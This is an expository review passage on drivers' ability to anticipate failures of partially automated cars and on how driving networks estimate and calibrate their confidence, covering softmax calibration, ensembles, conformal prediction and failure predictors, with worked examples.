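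The errors also don't resemble human ones. People tend to expect trouble where they would have trouble themselves, and for some failures this works. Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees took over in bad weather, around roadworks and in heavy traffic. But one driver's car kept slamming on the brakes on an empty desert road with ten miles of visibility, where driving is about as easy as it gets. Another driver checked the dashcam footage for a person or an animal after a swerve violent enough to pull an arm off the armrest, and found nothing. Some also described being told to take over at once, at night with nobody around, and never learning why. Drivers can't learn much from events with no visible cause, except perhaps that anything may happen at any time, which doesn't help them decide when to get ready.

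Software updates then make what drivers have learned about the system unreliable. One interviewee tested every new version on the same sections of road. If it did something really bad on a section a few times, this driver avoided using the system there until the next update. Others stopped using it altogether after a bad release. Testing each version is about as good a method as a private owner could devise, but it works only for roads that the owner knows, and several interviewees kept the system off or supervised it closely in unfamiliar places. The average owner is also unlikely to be dedicated enough to test every update. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited their interviewees through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers.

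Drivers' predictions are also hard to check because intervening prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done. One interviewee described waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, unsure how the car would accelerate, and said "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out". Another turned the system off because a woman and her dog were standing on a corner. The driver didn't expect to hit them, but feared an embarrassingly bad turn. Both drivers predicted a failure, and nobody will ever know if they were right. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary. Unnecessary takeovers are worth accepting for safety, but because of them the interviews can only show when drivers expect failures, not how well they predict them.

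### Asking for a prediction before the outcome

Videos avoid this problem because the car can carry on and crash without hurting anybody. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 university students short simulated drives in what they described as a Level 3 car. To create too much or too little trust, the researchers began each session with ten videos in which the car never failed, or ten in which it always did. The students then watched 20 more. The car failed in one, four or six of these, depending on the session, which the researchers call accuracy levels of 95%, 80% and 70%.

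Each video paused for nine seconds just before the car's response, and the students said whether they wanted to take over. Then they saw what happened, could change their answer, and rated their trust in the car. Ayoub and colleagues measured how often the first answer matched the outcome. An answer matched if the student chose to take over when the car was about to fail, or to leave it alone when it was about to cope. The match rate didn't differ significantly between the three accuracy levels, but it was higher among students who had started with ten successes. That doesn't necessarily mean they were better at spotting failures, because leaving the car alone is usually the right answer when the car copes in most videos.

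The trust ratings did follow accuracy, and Ayoub and colleagues conclude that people can quickly adjust their trust to a car's performance. But the students gave each rating after they had seen the outcome, so the ratings don't show that they could predict a failure. Trust dropped sharply for a video in which the car failed and was significantly higher again in the next one in which it coped. These reactions alone could give a session with six failures a lower average than a session with one, even if nobody had learned anything about the car.

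The experiment was also an easy test in one respect, because the failures happened only in bad weather, which appeared in just three of the successful scenarios. A student who took over whenever there was fog or snow would have been wrong at most three times in 20. Failures on a clear day, like the ones that puzzled the Tesla drivers, would be a much harder test.

IIHS used videos to test whether people can tell when the car has not detected something. Eighty volunteers watched recordings from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes E-Class and explained what its adaptive cruise control and lane centring were doing. Half of them first had a short briefing on the dashboard icons. Almost everyone could tell when the car had adjusted its speed or detected a vehicle ahead. But when a vehicle ahead was still out of the system's range, most people struggled to understand what was happening, with or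 without the briefing. The briefing did help people notice that lane centring was inactive, but they often couldn't say why. That is a serious gap, because drivers would need to know the reason to predict the next lapse.

### Knowing the limit and hitting the object

The most direct comparison of general and applied knowledge comes from the test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, in which 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the recordings to see what the drivers did in the last seconds. Before the drive, 16 of the drivers had read written instructions and 60 had received detailed classroom training. The researchers had explained which situations would require the driver to intervene, giving an object in the lane as one example.

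During the drive, the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h while a safety driver in the back seat secretly controlled it in place of the automation. At the end, the participants came over a crest and saw the obstacle, a garbage bag or an inflatable car, about 200 metres ahead. The vehicle in front soon hid it again, then moved aside when the obstacle was about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, away. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

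After the event, the drivers rated how far they had trusted the automation to handle it. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust crashed, nor did the four in between. The high-trust and low-trust groups both showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, so the high-trust drivers were generally no slower to notice it. But the median high-trust driver began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the median low-trust driver. Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel and about half never steered. 95% later said they had expected the car to act, despite having been told that it might not.

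Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay by what each driver expected to see. As a car approaches an object, the object's image grows faster and faster. A driver who expects no help from the car steers once the growth becomes alarming. A driver who expects the car to react will tolerate more growth, because the object would look much the same just before the car responded. At motorway speeds, a trusting driver loses a lot of time by waiting for the system to brake. This explanation is incomplete, because 25 high-trust drivers got past the obstacle. Those who crashed seemed to react with surprise later than those who didn't, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

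Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no detectable difference to how many crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to (26%). Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that holding the wheel might still help in other emergencies, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way, because a driver could counter the movement by reflex.

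The link between trust and crashing is weaker evidence than it looks, because drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an inflatable car has a good reason to say that they trusted the automation. People on a test track, with researchers in the back seat, might also assume that nobody would let them come to harm. Even so, ignorance does not easily explain the result. The drivers had heard about this kind of failure about an hour or less before it happened, and half an hour of faultless driving was enough for many of them to expect the opposite. Since a private owner may drive for months without a failure, a briefing at the dealership would probably lose at least as much of its effect.

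More recent experiments put drivers in similar situations. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later when they were supervising than when they were driving, and had less time left before a collision. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) used a silent failure, in which the car steers towards a motorcycle without warning. The researchers told participants in advance that the automation might detect objects falsely and cause a collision. They also varied the motorcycle's position to stop people from learning where the danger would come from. But the failure happened in every automated trial, so participants had good reason to expect one, unlike the owner of a reliable car.

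These experiments measure whether people respond, but a late response doesn't reveal what the driver had predicted. Researchers could measure prediction separately by pausing a simulated drive at unannounced moments and asking what the car will do next. This would work especially well if the car sometimes failed in good weather and sometimes handled difficult scenes safely. On public roads, the nearest equivalent would be to record a driver's prediction and then let the car continue, but researchers couldn't responsibly do this when the driver predicted a crash.

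If drivers can hold the right general belief and still expect the wrong thing, a well-timed reminder may work better than teaching them beforehand. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that a warning in their scenario would have made drivers anticipate the collision sooner, and that the earlier the warning came, the sooner they would have acted. The car could give such a warning only if its software could estimate how likely it was to be wrong.

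## How a perception system computes its confidence

### The score that comes for free

The simplest estimate of a likely error costs nothing extra, because a perception network computes it on the way to choosing a label. The network's raw score for label k is known as a logit, zₖ, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these numbers is the network's confidence. Suppose the box around the figure at the kerb gets logits of 2.0 for "pedestrian", 0.7 for "cyclist" and 0.1 for "background". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.01 and 1.11, which add up to 10.51, so the confidence in "pedestrian" is 7.39 ÷ 10.51, or 0.70.

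A detector usually draws several overlapping boxes around the same object, and a clean-up step keeps the best-scoring one and discards the rest. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes an alternative that combines all the redundant boxes by Bayesian inference, so that differences in their positions can still affect the result.

The softmax formula does not guarantee that an output of 0.70 means a 70% chance of being right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain how training can push the number too high. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its error score on them by becoming more confident. It is then just as confident on new images, where it makes more mistakes.

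### Measuring and correcting the scores

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. One sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ ÷ n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here is a made-up detector with 1,000 boxes in three bins:

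| Score | Boxes | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.10, so the detector's confidence is off by 10 percentage points on average. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest using the largest gap instead, which is 0.12 here. This gap is in the top bin, which holds the boxes that the rest of the software is most likely to treat as correct.

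Even a calibration error of zero doesn't show which boxes are wrong. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a model that answers questions about driving scenes. The model's calibration error was relatively low, but its uncertainty was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A detector's calibration error also covers only the boxes the detector drew, so it leaves out any pedestrian the detector missed.

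The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T. Engineers choose T to fit a set of labelled images that the network didn't train on. With T = 2, the logits for the box at the kerb become 1.0, 0.35 and 0.05, and the confidence in "pedestrian" falls from 0.70 to 0.52. The top label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, and the extra work is one division per logit. With only two possible labels, the ranking of boxes by confidence also stays the same, so the wrong ones are no easier to pick out than before.

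Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to choose the temperature T come from the same distribution as the images the network will process later. A value of T chosen using images from dry, bright days could therefore be wrong in snow, when an accurate confidence estimate would be most useful to a driver.

### Predicting the size of the error

Softmax works for labels, but a car also needs to estimate quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. A network can output two numbers for each of these, the estimate ŷ and a variance σ² that expresses how far off it may be. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, train such a network by minimizing this penalty, where y is the true value:

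(y − ŷ)² ÷ 2σ² + ½ log σ²

If a distance estimate is off by 3 metres, the penalty is 4.5 for σ = 1, about 1.6 for σ = 3 and about 2.3 for σ = 10. Claiming too much precision (a small σ) increases the first term of the penalty and claiming too little increases the second, so the penalty is lowest when σ matches the actual error. The training images don't need uncertainty labels. The network learns to give a large variance to the kinds of input on which it is often wrong, such as distant objects and reflective surfaces.

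Kendall and Gal adapt the method to labels by having the network output a mean and a spread for each logit. The software then draws several noisy versions of the logits, applies softmax to each and averages the results. The network itself runs only once, so the extra computing is negligible. *Can We Trust You?* (2019), from Bosch and Ulm University, applies this kind of direct prediction to a lidar detector, partly because it adds so little computing.

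In this way, the network learns aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. An overexposed image stays ambiguous however many images the network has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned and, by the usual definition, more training data could reduce it. A predicted variance can miss epistemic uncertainty entirely. If a network has never seen an overturned lorry, its training hasn't taught it to predict a large variance for one.

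### Running many networks instead of one

Engineers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty by comparing the outputs of several networks that all fit the training data. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer.

Monte Carlo dropout gets the several networks out of one. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. Engineers normally turn it off when training ends, but here they leave it on, so that every pass over the same image uses a slightly different network. For labels, they average the softmax outputs. For distances, the variance has two parts:

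total variance ≈ variance of the estimates across passes + average predicted variance

Suppose three passes through the network put a car at 38, 40 and 42 metres, each with a predicted variance of 4. The variance among the three estimates is 2.7 (epistemic uncertainty). Adding the predicted variance of 4 (aleatoric uncertainty) gives a total of 6.7, or a standard deviation of about 2.6 metres. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies the same addition to forecasts of where other vehicles will go.

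The delay from repeated dropout passes is a serious problem at driving speed. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds per image on a graphics card of the time. Fifty dropout passes raised that to about 7.5 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels about 235 metres. Driving software is now much faster. *DriveSafer* (2026) builds on a planner that runs at 45 frames per second, or 22 milliseconds per frame. Fifty passes in a row would still take 1.1 seconds, half the time that the driver in the stopped-car example had to respond. Ten passes would take 0.22 seconds, in which the car would travel 7 metres. Engineers can reduce the delay by using dropout only in the last few layers, so that the software computes the earlier ones once.

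A deep ensemble is the version that needs more computation. Engineers train several networks from different random starting points and run all of them on each frame. Five networks need five times the training and, without extra hardware, five times the computing time in the car. *Mimir* (2025), which presents a method for end-to-end driving, lists the extra computation as a drawback of ensembles.

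### Separating doubt from disagreement

An ensemble's average doesn't always show why it is uncertain. If the average for "pedestrian" is 0.5, every member may have given a probability near 0.5, or half may have given probabilities near 1 and the other half near 0. Entropy makes it possible to tell these cases apart. The entropy of a set of probabilities is H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. It is 0 when one label is certain, and 1 when two labels each have a probability of 0.5.

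Let pₘ(c) be the probability that member m gives to label c, and let p̄(c) be the average over all M members. The entropy of the average is

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄(c) log₂ p̄(c)

Since p̄(c) is the mean of the pₘ(c), this equals

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σ_c pₘ(c) log₂ p̄(c)

The average of the members' own entropies is

−(1/M) Σₘ Σ_c pₘ(c) log₂ pₘ(c)

Subtracting the average entropy from the entropy of the average leaves

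(1/M) Σₘ Σ_c pₘ(c) log₂ [pₘ(c) ÷ p̄(c)]

This remainder is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much one would expect to learn about the label from finding out which member to believe. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the members give the same probabilities. So the entropy of the average is the sum of the expected entropy, which researchers treat as aleatoric, and the mutual information, which they treat as epistemic.

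Two ensembles can both average 0.5 for "pedestrian" against "no pedestrian", giving a total entropy of 1 bit, but differ in mutual information, which is the total minus the members' expected entropy. If every member outputs 0.5, each has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If half the members output 0.99 and half output 0.01, each has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. In the first case, the car might do best to slow down and wait for a clearer view. A clearer view may not help in the second case, because each member's output is already close to 0 or 1.

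Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that mutual information doesn't always match the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, which is the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. In the proof, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In another region, a single hidden fact determines the label. No amount of data from the first region reveals that fact, so the mutual information stays at its maximum, but one example from the second region reduces it to zero. Similarly, if a carmaker's test cars never drive in cities with trams, another million miles on the same roads would teach the network nothing about trams, while a short trip through a city with trams might teach it a lot.

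Young also shows that disagreement within an ensemble can depend more on how engineers trained it than on what the data leave uncertain. With one kind of training, the disagreement shrinks to zero even though the true uncertainty does not change. With another, it reflects the random starting values. This matters for warnings because networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. If every network mistakes the white side of a trailer for bright sky, they all agree, and both parts of the entropy can be close to zero.

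### Measuring distance from the training data

Single-pass methods try to get an epistemic estimate without running the network again. Many of them compare the network's internal summary of the current input, a list of numbers known as an embedding, with the embeddings of its training examples. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, do this for a simulated robot arm rather than a car. They measure the similarity of two embeddings z and z′ by

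k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² ÷ 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The uncertainty of a new input z, given the stored training embeddings Z, is

u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

K contains the similarities between the stored examples, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. With one stored example, the formula reduces to 1 − k² ÷ (1 + λ). The uncertainty is almost 0 if the new input is identical to the stored one, about 0.63 at a distance of ℓ, and above 0.999 at a distance of 3ℓ.

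Keller and colleagues can add this method to a trained model without changing the model, and it produced scores up to about 50 times faster than an ensemble did. The method depends on the network giving unfamiliar inputs unfamiliar embeddings. If training has left the network insensitive to whatever distinguishes an overturned lorry from open road, the two embeddings will be close together and the estimated uncertainty for the lorry will be low. Unfamiliar inputs also don't always lead to failure, since a car may have no trouble driving past a building unlike any in its training data.

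*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes a compromise between running one network and running several. It adds a second output stage to a network that maps the road, and treats a large difference between the two stages' results as a sign of uncertainty. This takes little extra computation because most of the network runs only once, but the two stages also share most of the network's errors.

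### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction provides a guarantee about how often the car will miss a danger, and it works with any model, however badly calibrated. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a monitor that takes a camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it and estimates the probability that the path is unsafe, meaning that following it for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision.

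A simplified version for unsafe paths goes like this:

1. Collect n paths that turned out to be unsafe and that the model didn't train on.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the model's probability of "unsafe", so that a high score means a bad miss.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
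5. On the road, raise an alarm whenever the new path's score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 unsafe paths and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the model gives "unsafe" a probability of at least 0.2.

The proof assumes that the next unsafe path comes from the same source as the 99 others, so that the 100 paths are equally likely to have come in any order, a property statisticians call exchangeability. The new path's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90. The monitor therefore catches at least 90% of unsafe paths on average, even if the model's probabilities are meaningless, and it adds only one comparison to the car's computation.

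If the model can't tell safe paths from unsafe ones, conformal prediction can still keep its guarantee, but only by sounding the alarm almost all the time. In Marques and colleagues' simulations, catching almost 90% of unsafe paths meant raising an alarm on about half of the safe ones. Stricter targets also need more data. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 1% takes at least 99 unsafe examples, and a rate of 0.1% takes at least 999. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, and the monitor has to sound the alarm every time.

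Calibrating on unsafe paths separately matters because they are rare. If 5% of paths were unsafe, a monitor could miss every one and still classify 95% of paths correctly. The guarantee is also an average over scenes, so the monitor might catch nearly every unsafe path on motorways and far fewer at junctions. Marques and colleagues adjust the threshold by giving more weight to past scenes that resemble the current one. This can help in practice, but no method can guarantee 90% for every individual scene from finite data without further assumptions.

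Exchangeability is hard to achieve in driving. If a car waits behind the same lorry for ten seconds, a camera at 20 frames per second records 200 nearly identical images, which together provide little more information than one image. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) therefore calibrates on whole drives instead of separate moments. This is more defensible, but a hundred examples then require a hundred drives. It also doesn't help with distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is used and those it was trained on. For example, a threshold set using summer drives carries no guarantee in snow.

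### Passing uncertainty to the planner

The car can use these confidence estimates itself before any reach the driver. McAllister and colleagues propose a map of the area around the car that shows how likely each spot is to be occupied. Each tracked object contributes in proportion to the probability that it exists, and its contribution is spread over the places where it might be. The pedestrian with a score of 0.4, whom a cut-off would remove, would add a faint patch along the kerb, and the planner could leave the patch some room or slow the car a little. A cut-off can also cause needless braking by treating a shadow with a score of 0.51 as a definite pedestrian.

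Hard labels could hide the risk in their example of the oncoming car that may turn across the automated car's path. Suppose, using invented numbers, that perception gives a probability of 0.3 that the other car is in the turning lane. Cars in that lane turn 80% of the time, and cars in other lanes turn 2% of the time. If perception passes on the 0.3, the planner calculates the chance of a turn as 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 25%. If perception passes on only its best guess, "not in the turning lane", the planner calculates a 2% chance. A planner that slows down for any risk above 5% would slow down only in the first case.

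McAllister and colleagues want the car to postpone any hard decision until it has to act, and then to choose the action with the best expected result. Sometimes that action will be to move slightly for a better view. They doubt that the uncertainties from ensembles can always be combined meaningfully across components. They also point out that errors in these approximations accumulate along the chain. If the perception component had been overconfident and passed on 0.01 instead of 0.3, the planner would have calculated a risk of about 3% and driven on as before.

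The prediction methods that took no account of perception's uncertainty in 2017 now have successors that do. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) passes on the uncertain positions of lane lines and other map elements, along with the confidence that each exists, to the network that forecasts how vehicles will move. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, bring uncertainty into an end-to-end planner. Their network gives each spot on an overhead map a probability p that the car can drive there. With H as the entropy of p, the spot's safety score is

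S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

A spot with p = 0.99 scores 0.95, one with p = 0.9 scores 0.71, and a toss-up scores 0.5. The planner rates each possible path by the lowest score along it, so one doubtful patch gives the whole path a low score. The method covers only aleatoric uncertainty, so a road surface that the network confidently misjudged would still get a high score.

### Confidence in the manoeuvre itself

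An end-to-end network may have no object scores, but engineers can measure its confidence in its driving decision directly. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) sample many versions of a steering network using dropout or other methods. They define the car's confidence as the share of versions that would steer within a small margin of the chosen angle.

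If an obstacle is in the middle of the road, for example, the network may be equally likely to steer left or right. The average of the two is straight ahead, into the obstacle. No version of the network would steer near that angle, so the confidence is 0, which is a reason for the car not to go straight. If the controller picks left instead, half the versions would do the same and the confidence is 0.5, even though left and right may both be safe. Low confidence can therefore mean either that the car has two good options or that it has none.

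Michelmore and colleagues also give a formula for how many versions to sample. To estimate the confidence to within θ, with a probability of at most γ of being further off, it is enough to have

n > ln(2/γ) ÷ 2θ²

The formula requires 738 samples to guarantee, with 95% certainty, that an estimate is within 0.05 of the value that unlimited sampling would give. With 50 samples, it guarantees only that the estimate is within about 0.19. This guarantee concerns how well the samples represent the distribution of the network's outputs, all of which may be wrong.

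More recent work tries to read danger from inside the network. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, train a small add-on, known as a probe, on simulated drives that ended in failure. It gives a risk score ℓᵢ to each of the N elements in the driving network's internal picture, which represent other road users, the car's own plans and the road layout. It then combines the scores as

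g = log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ)]

and converts g to a warning level between 0 and 1. If one element out of 20 scores 4 and the rest score −4, a plain average would be −3.6, for a warning level of 0.03. The formula gives about 1.0, for a warning level of 0.73, so a single dangerous vehicle doesn't get lost among 19 harmless elements. The probe adds 2.67% to the running time, far less than even one extra pass.

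It isn't clear that engineers need to look inside the network to predict failures. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found that a monitor could predict failures at least as well from the car's speed, its instructions and its planned path as from the network's internal state. A probe also can't find information that the network hasn't computed. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, just before near-collisions, driving networks often fail to predict in time where nearby vehicles will go.

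Vision-language models, which take in images and text, can write out a driving plan piece by piece, with a probability for each piece. These probabilities can also be used to measure confidence. *UNCAP* (2025) uses the negative logarithm of the whole plan's probability as its uncertainty, while *HiST-VLA* (2026) uses the geometric mean of the pieces' probabilities as the confidence in a path. If four pieces have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.1, the whole plan has a probability of 0.07, but the geometric mean is 0.58. The geometric mean doesn't automatically fall as plans get longer, but it partly hides the unlikely piece, which might be the one that takes the car into another lane. Wording can also affect the probabilities, since a model may split its probability between "slow down" and "reduce speed" even when almost all of it is on braking.

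*LUNA-AD* (2026) has a language model make the same decision several times, then has a second model assess how likely each answer is to be correct. A model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage. This kind of confidence is the easiest for a driver to understand and probably the least trustworthy. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, such statements tend to be overconfident and may imitate how people write about certainty instead of reflecting the model's actual uncertainty.

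### What no score can cover

A better formula can't give a confidence score to an object the car never detected. Tests can also leave out what the system missed. When Advani and colleagues assessed a network that maps lanes, they ignored lanes with a confidence below 0.30 and dropped any frame in which no remaining lane matched a real one. This is reasonable for measuring how accurately the network draws the lanes it finds, but it excludes the frames where the network did worst. Overhead maps like Ryu and colleagues' partly address the problem by giving a value to every spot, including a kerb that looks empty. However, they can flag a missed object only if the network assigns some uncertainty to that spot. Objects hidden from the sensors are even harder to account for. In *ExecDiffuser* (2026), the rate at which a planner's check wrongly accepted bad plans was 2.70% overall and 5.14% at intersections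 with a blocked view.

Object scores also can't simply be combined into a score for the manoeuvre. Suppose a car detects 30 objects, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.99. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one label is wrong is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. A driver who saw that number would take over at once, but most of those errors would involve parked cars and distant signs that make no difference to the car's path.

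A single confidence figure for the whole car has to be the probability of a particular kind of outcome, and researchers choose different ones. Liang and colleagues count collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and leaving the route, all within the next two seconds. Marques and colleagues count only collisions, so a car about to run a red light on an empty road would be classed as safe. In one of their tests, Advani and colleagues count a plan as a failure if it is on average more than 2 metres from the recorded path, which could include a good lane change. A driver who sees "90% confident" on the dashboard would need to know which failures the other 10% includes and how far ahead the prediction extends.

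## How well confidence foretells failure in tests

### Familiar images and damaged ones

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated. They tested networks that sort small photographs into 100 categories. The confidence of LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, differed from its accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on average. A 110-layer network made fewer mistakes, but its confidence was off by 16.5 points, mostly because it was too high. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's calibration error to 1.3 points, so overconfidence was fairly easy to fix for images like those in the training set.

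Driving conditions change, however, and the fix doesn't transfer well. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, damaged test photographs in 16 ways, such as by blurring them, at five levels of severity. All the methods they tried became less accurate and less well calibrated as the damage increased. For networks that sort photographs into ten categories, the calibration errors in percentage points were:

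| Method | Median over all kinds and levels of damage | Exceeded in the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 |

Ensembles held up best, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. But an average gap of 11 points is still large, and it was measured on damaged pictures of familiar things. When Ovadia and colleagues gave images that weren't digits to networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods still produced high confidence.

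Later work suggests that Guo's result is less general than it first appeared and that Ovadia's is more general. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most models were only slightly overconfident on familiar data but tended to become more overconfident as the data moved further from the training set. For object detectors, *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review, reports that confidence can become too high or too low when conditions change, and that the error can differ by object type, size and region. If confidence is too high for some objects and too low for others, a single temperature for the whole detector can't correct both errors.

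A newer approach adjusts confidence according to how unusual the input is. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) compares the detector's internal representation of each object with those of familiar objects. Its confidence was better calibrated than that from sampling or standard corrections on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, and on versions of those scenes with ten kinds of camera and lidar damage.

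Even perfect recalibration wouldn't help a detector find the objects it misses or locate the others more accurately. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues in which recalibration made a detector's confidence more reliable in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. In another experiment, by Oksuz and colleagues, a detector trained on one set of street images and tested on a different set failed mainly by missing objects, which have no score to recalibrate. Both groups chose their cut-offs using familiar data, so neither could guarantee a particular miss rate in the new conditions.

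Even perfect calibration doesn't show which outputs are wrong. Tests of self-driving systems therefore measure how many failures are preceded by a confidence-based warning, how early the warnings come, and how often they appear when no failure follows.

### Uncertainty before simulated crashes

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, trained a network to steer a simulated car at about 15 mph. The network crashed up to once per lap. They ran each camera image through it 128 times with dropout on and used mutual information to measure how much the outputs disagreed. The best threshold on this measure caught 73% of crashes three seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in 28% of the cases where no crash followed. They appear to have chosen the threshold on the same recordings they used to report these rates,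 so it would probably do worse on new ones.

In the first five crashes, the uncertainty first passed the threshold 3.5 to 7.5 seconds beforehand. These times may overstate how much warning the signal gives, because a signal that is high for 28% of ordinary driving will often be high a few seconds before a crash by coincidence. If checks one second apart were independent, the alarm would go off at least once in 90% of seven-second stretches of harmless driving. The most pronounced peaks in uncertainty came later, 1.2 to 5.2 seconds before the crash.

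Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, got much better results in the same simulator. They used more than 70 drives with over 250 failures, which they caused by adding conditions such as snow and darkness or by introducing faults into the network. They set the alarm threshold using normal drives. Dropout and ensembles both predicted most failures several seconds ahead, and the ensembles did so without false alarms.

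This is the most encouraging result for confidence signals, but the test was favourable to them. The failures happened largely in conditions such as a snowstorm at night, where an ensemble of networks trained to drive in sunshine should disagree. The car also only had to stay on the road, with no other traffic. A harder test would include ordinary-looking scenes that lead to failure and strange-looking ones that don't.

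### Predictors trained on past failures

Engineers can train a second network to recognize situations in which the driving network has failed, instead of measuring the driving network's uncertainty. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, did this with about 150,000 video sequences from Swiss roads. They trained a driving model on a third of the data, trained the failure predictor on the driving model's mistakes in another third, and tested both on the rest. The failure predictor needed separate data because the driving model made too few mistakes on its own training sequences.

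Hecker and colleagues' model predicted failures two seconds ahead. In the loosest of three definitions, a failure meant that the driving model's steering differed from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees or its speed by more than 5 km/h. They handed the scenes with the highest predicted risk to a human and compared this with handing over at regular intervals. They report a safety gain of 154% over regular handovers when the human drove 25% of the time. If this means that regular handovers left about 2.5 times as many failures, the predictor still missed around 30% of all failures. Under the strictest definition, 5 degrees or 2 km/h, the gain was only 19%.

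The trained predictor did better than dropout uncertainty from the driving model, but it had an unusual advantage. The driving model wasn't given the planned route, so it often "failed" at intersections only because it had no information about which way the human meant to turn. Intersections are easy to recognize in advance, which made these failures easier to predict. A car with a navigation system wouldn't fail for this reason.

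In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) used three months of data from BMW's research cars to predict real disengagements, when the automation switched off or a human took over. They trained a network on the last ten seconds before each disengagement, giving it only the car's own state, such as its speed, and the number of objects the car had detected. The network predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy.

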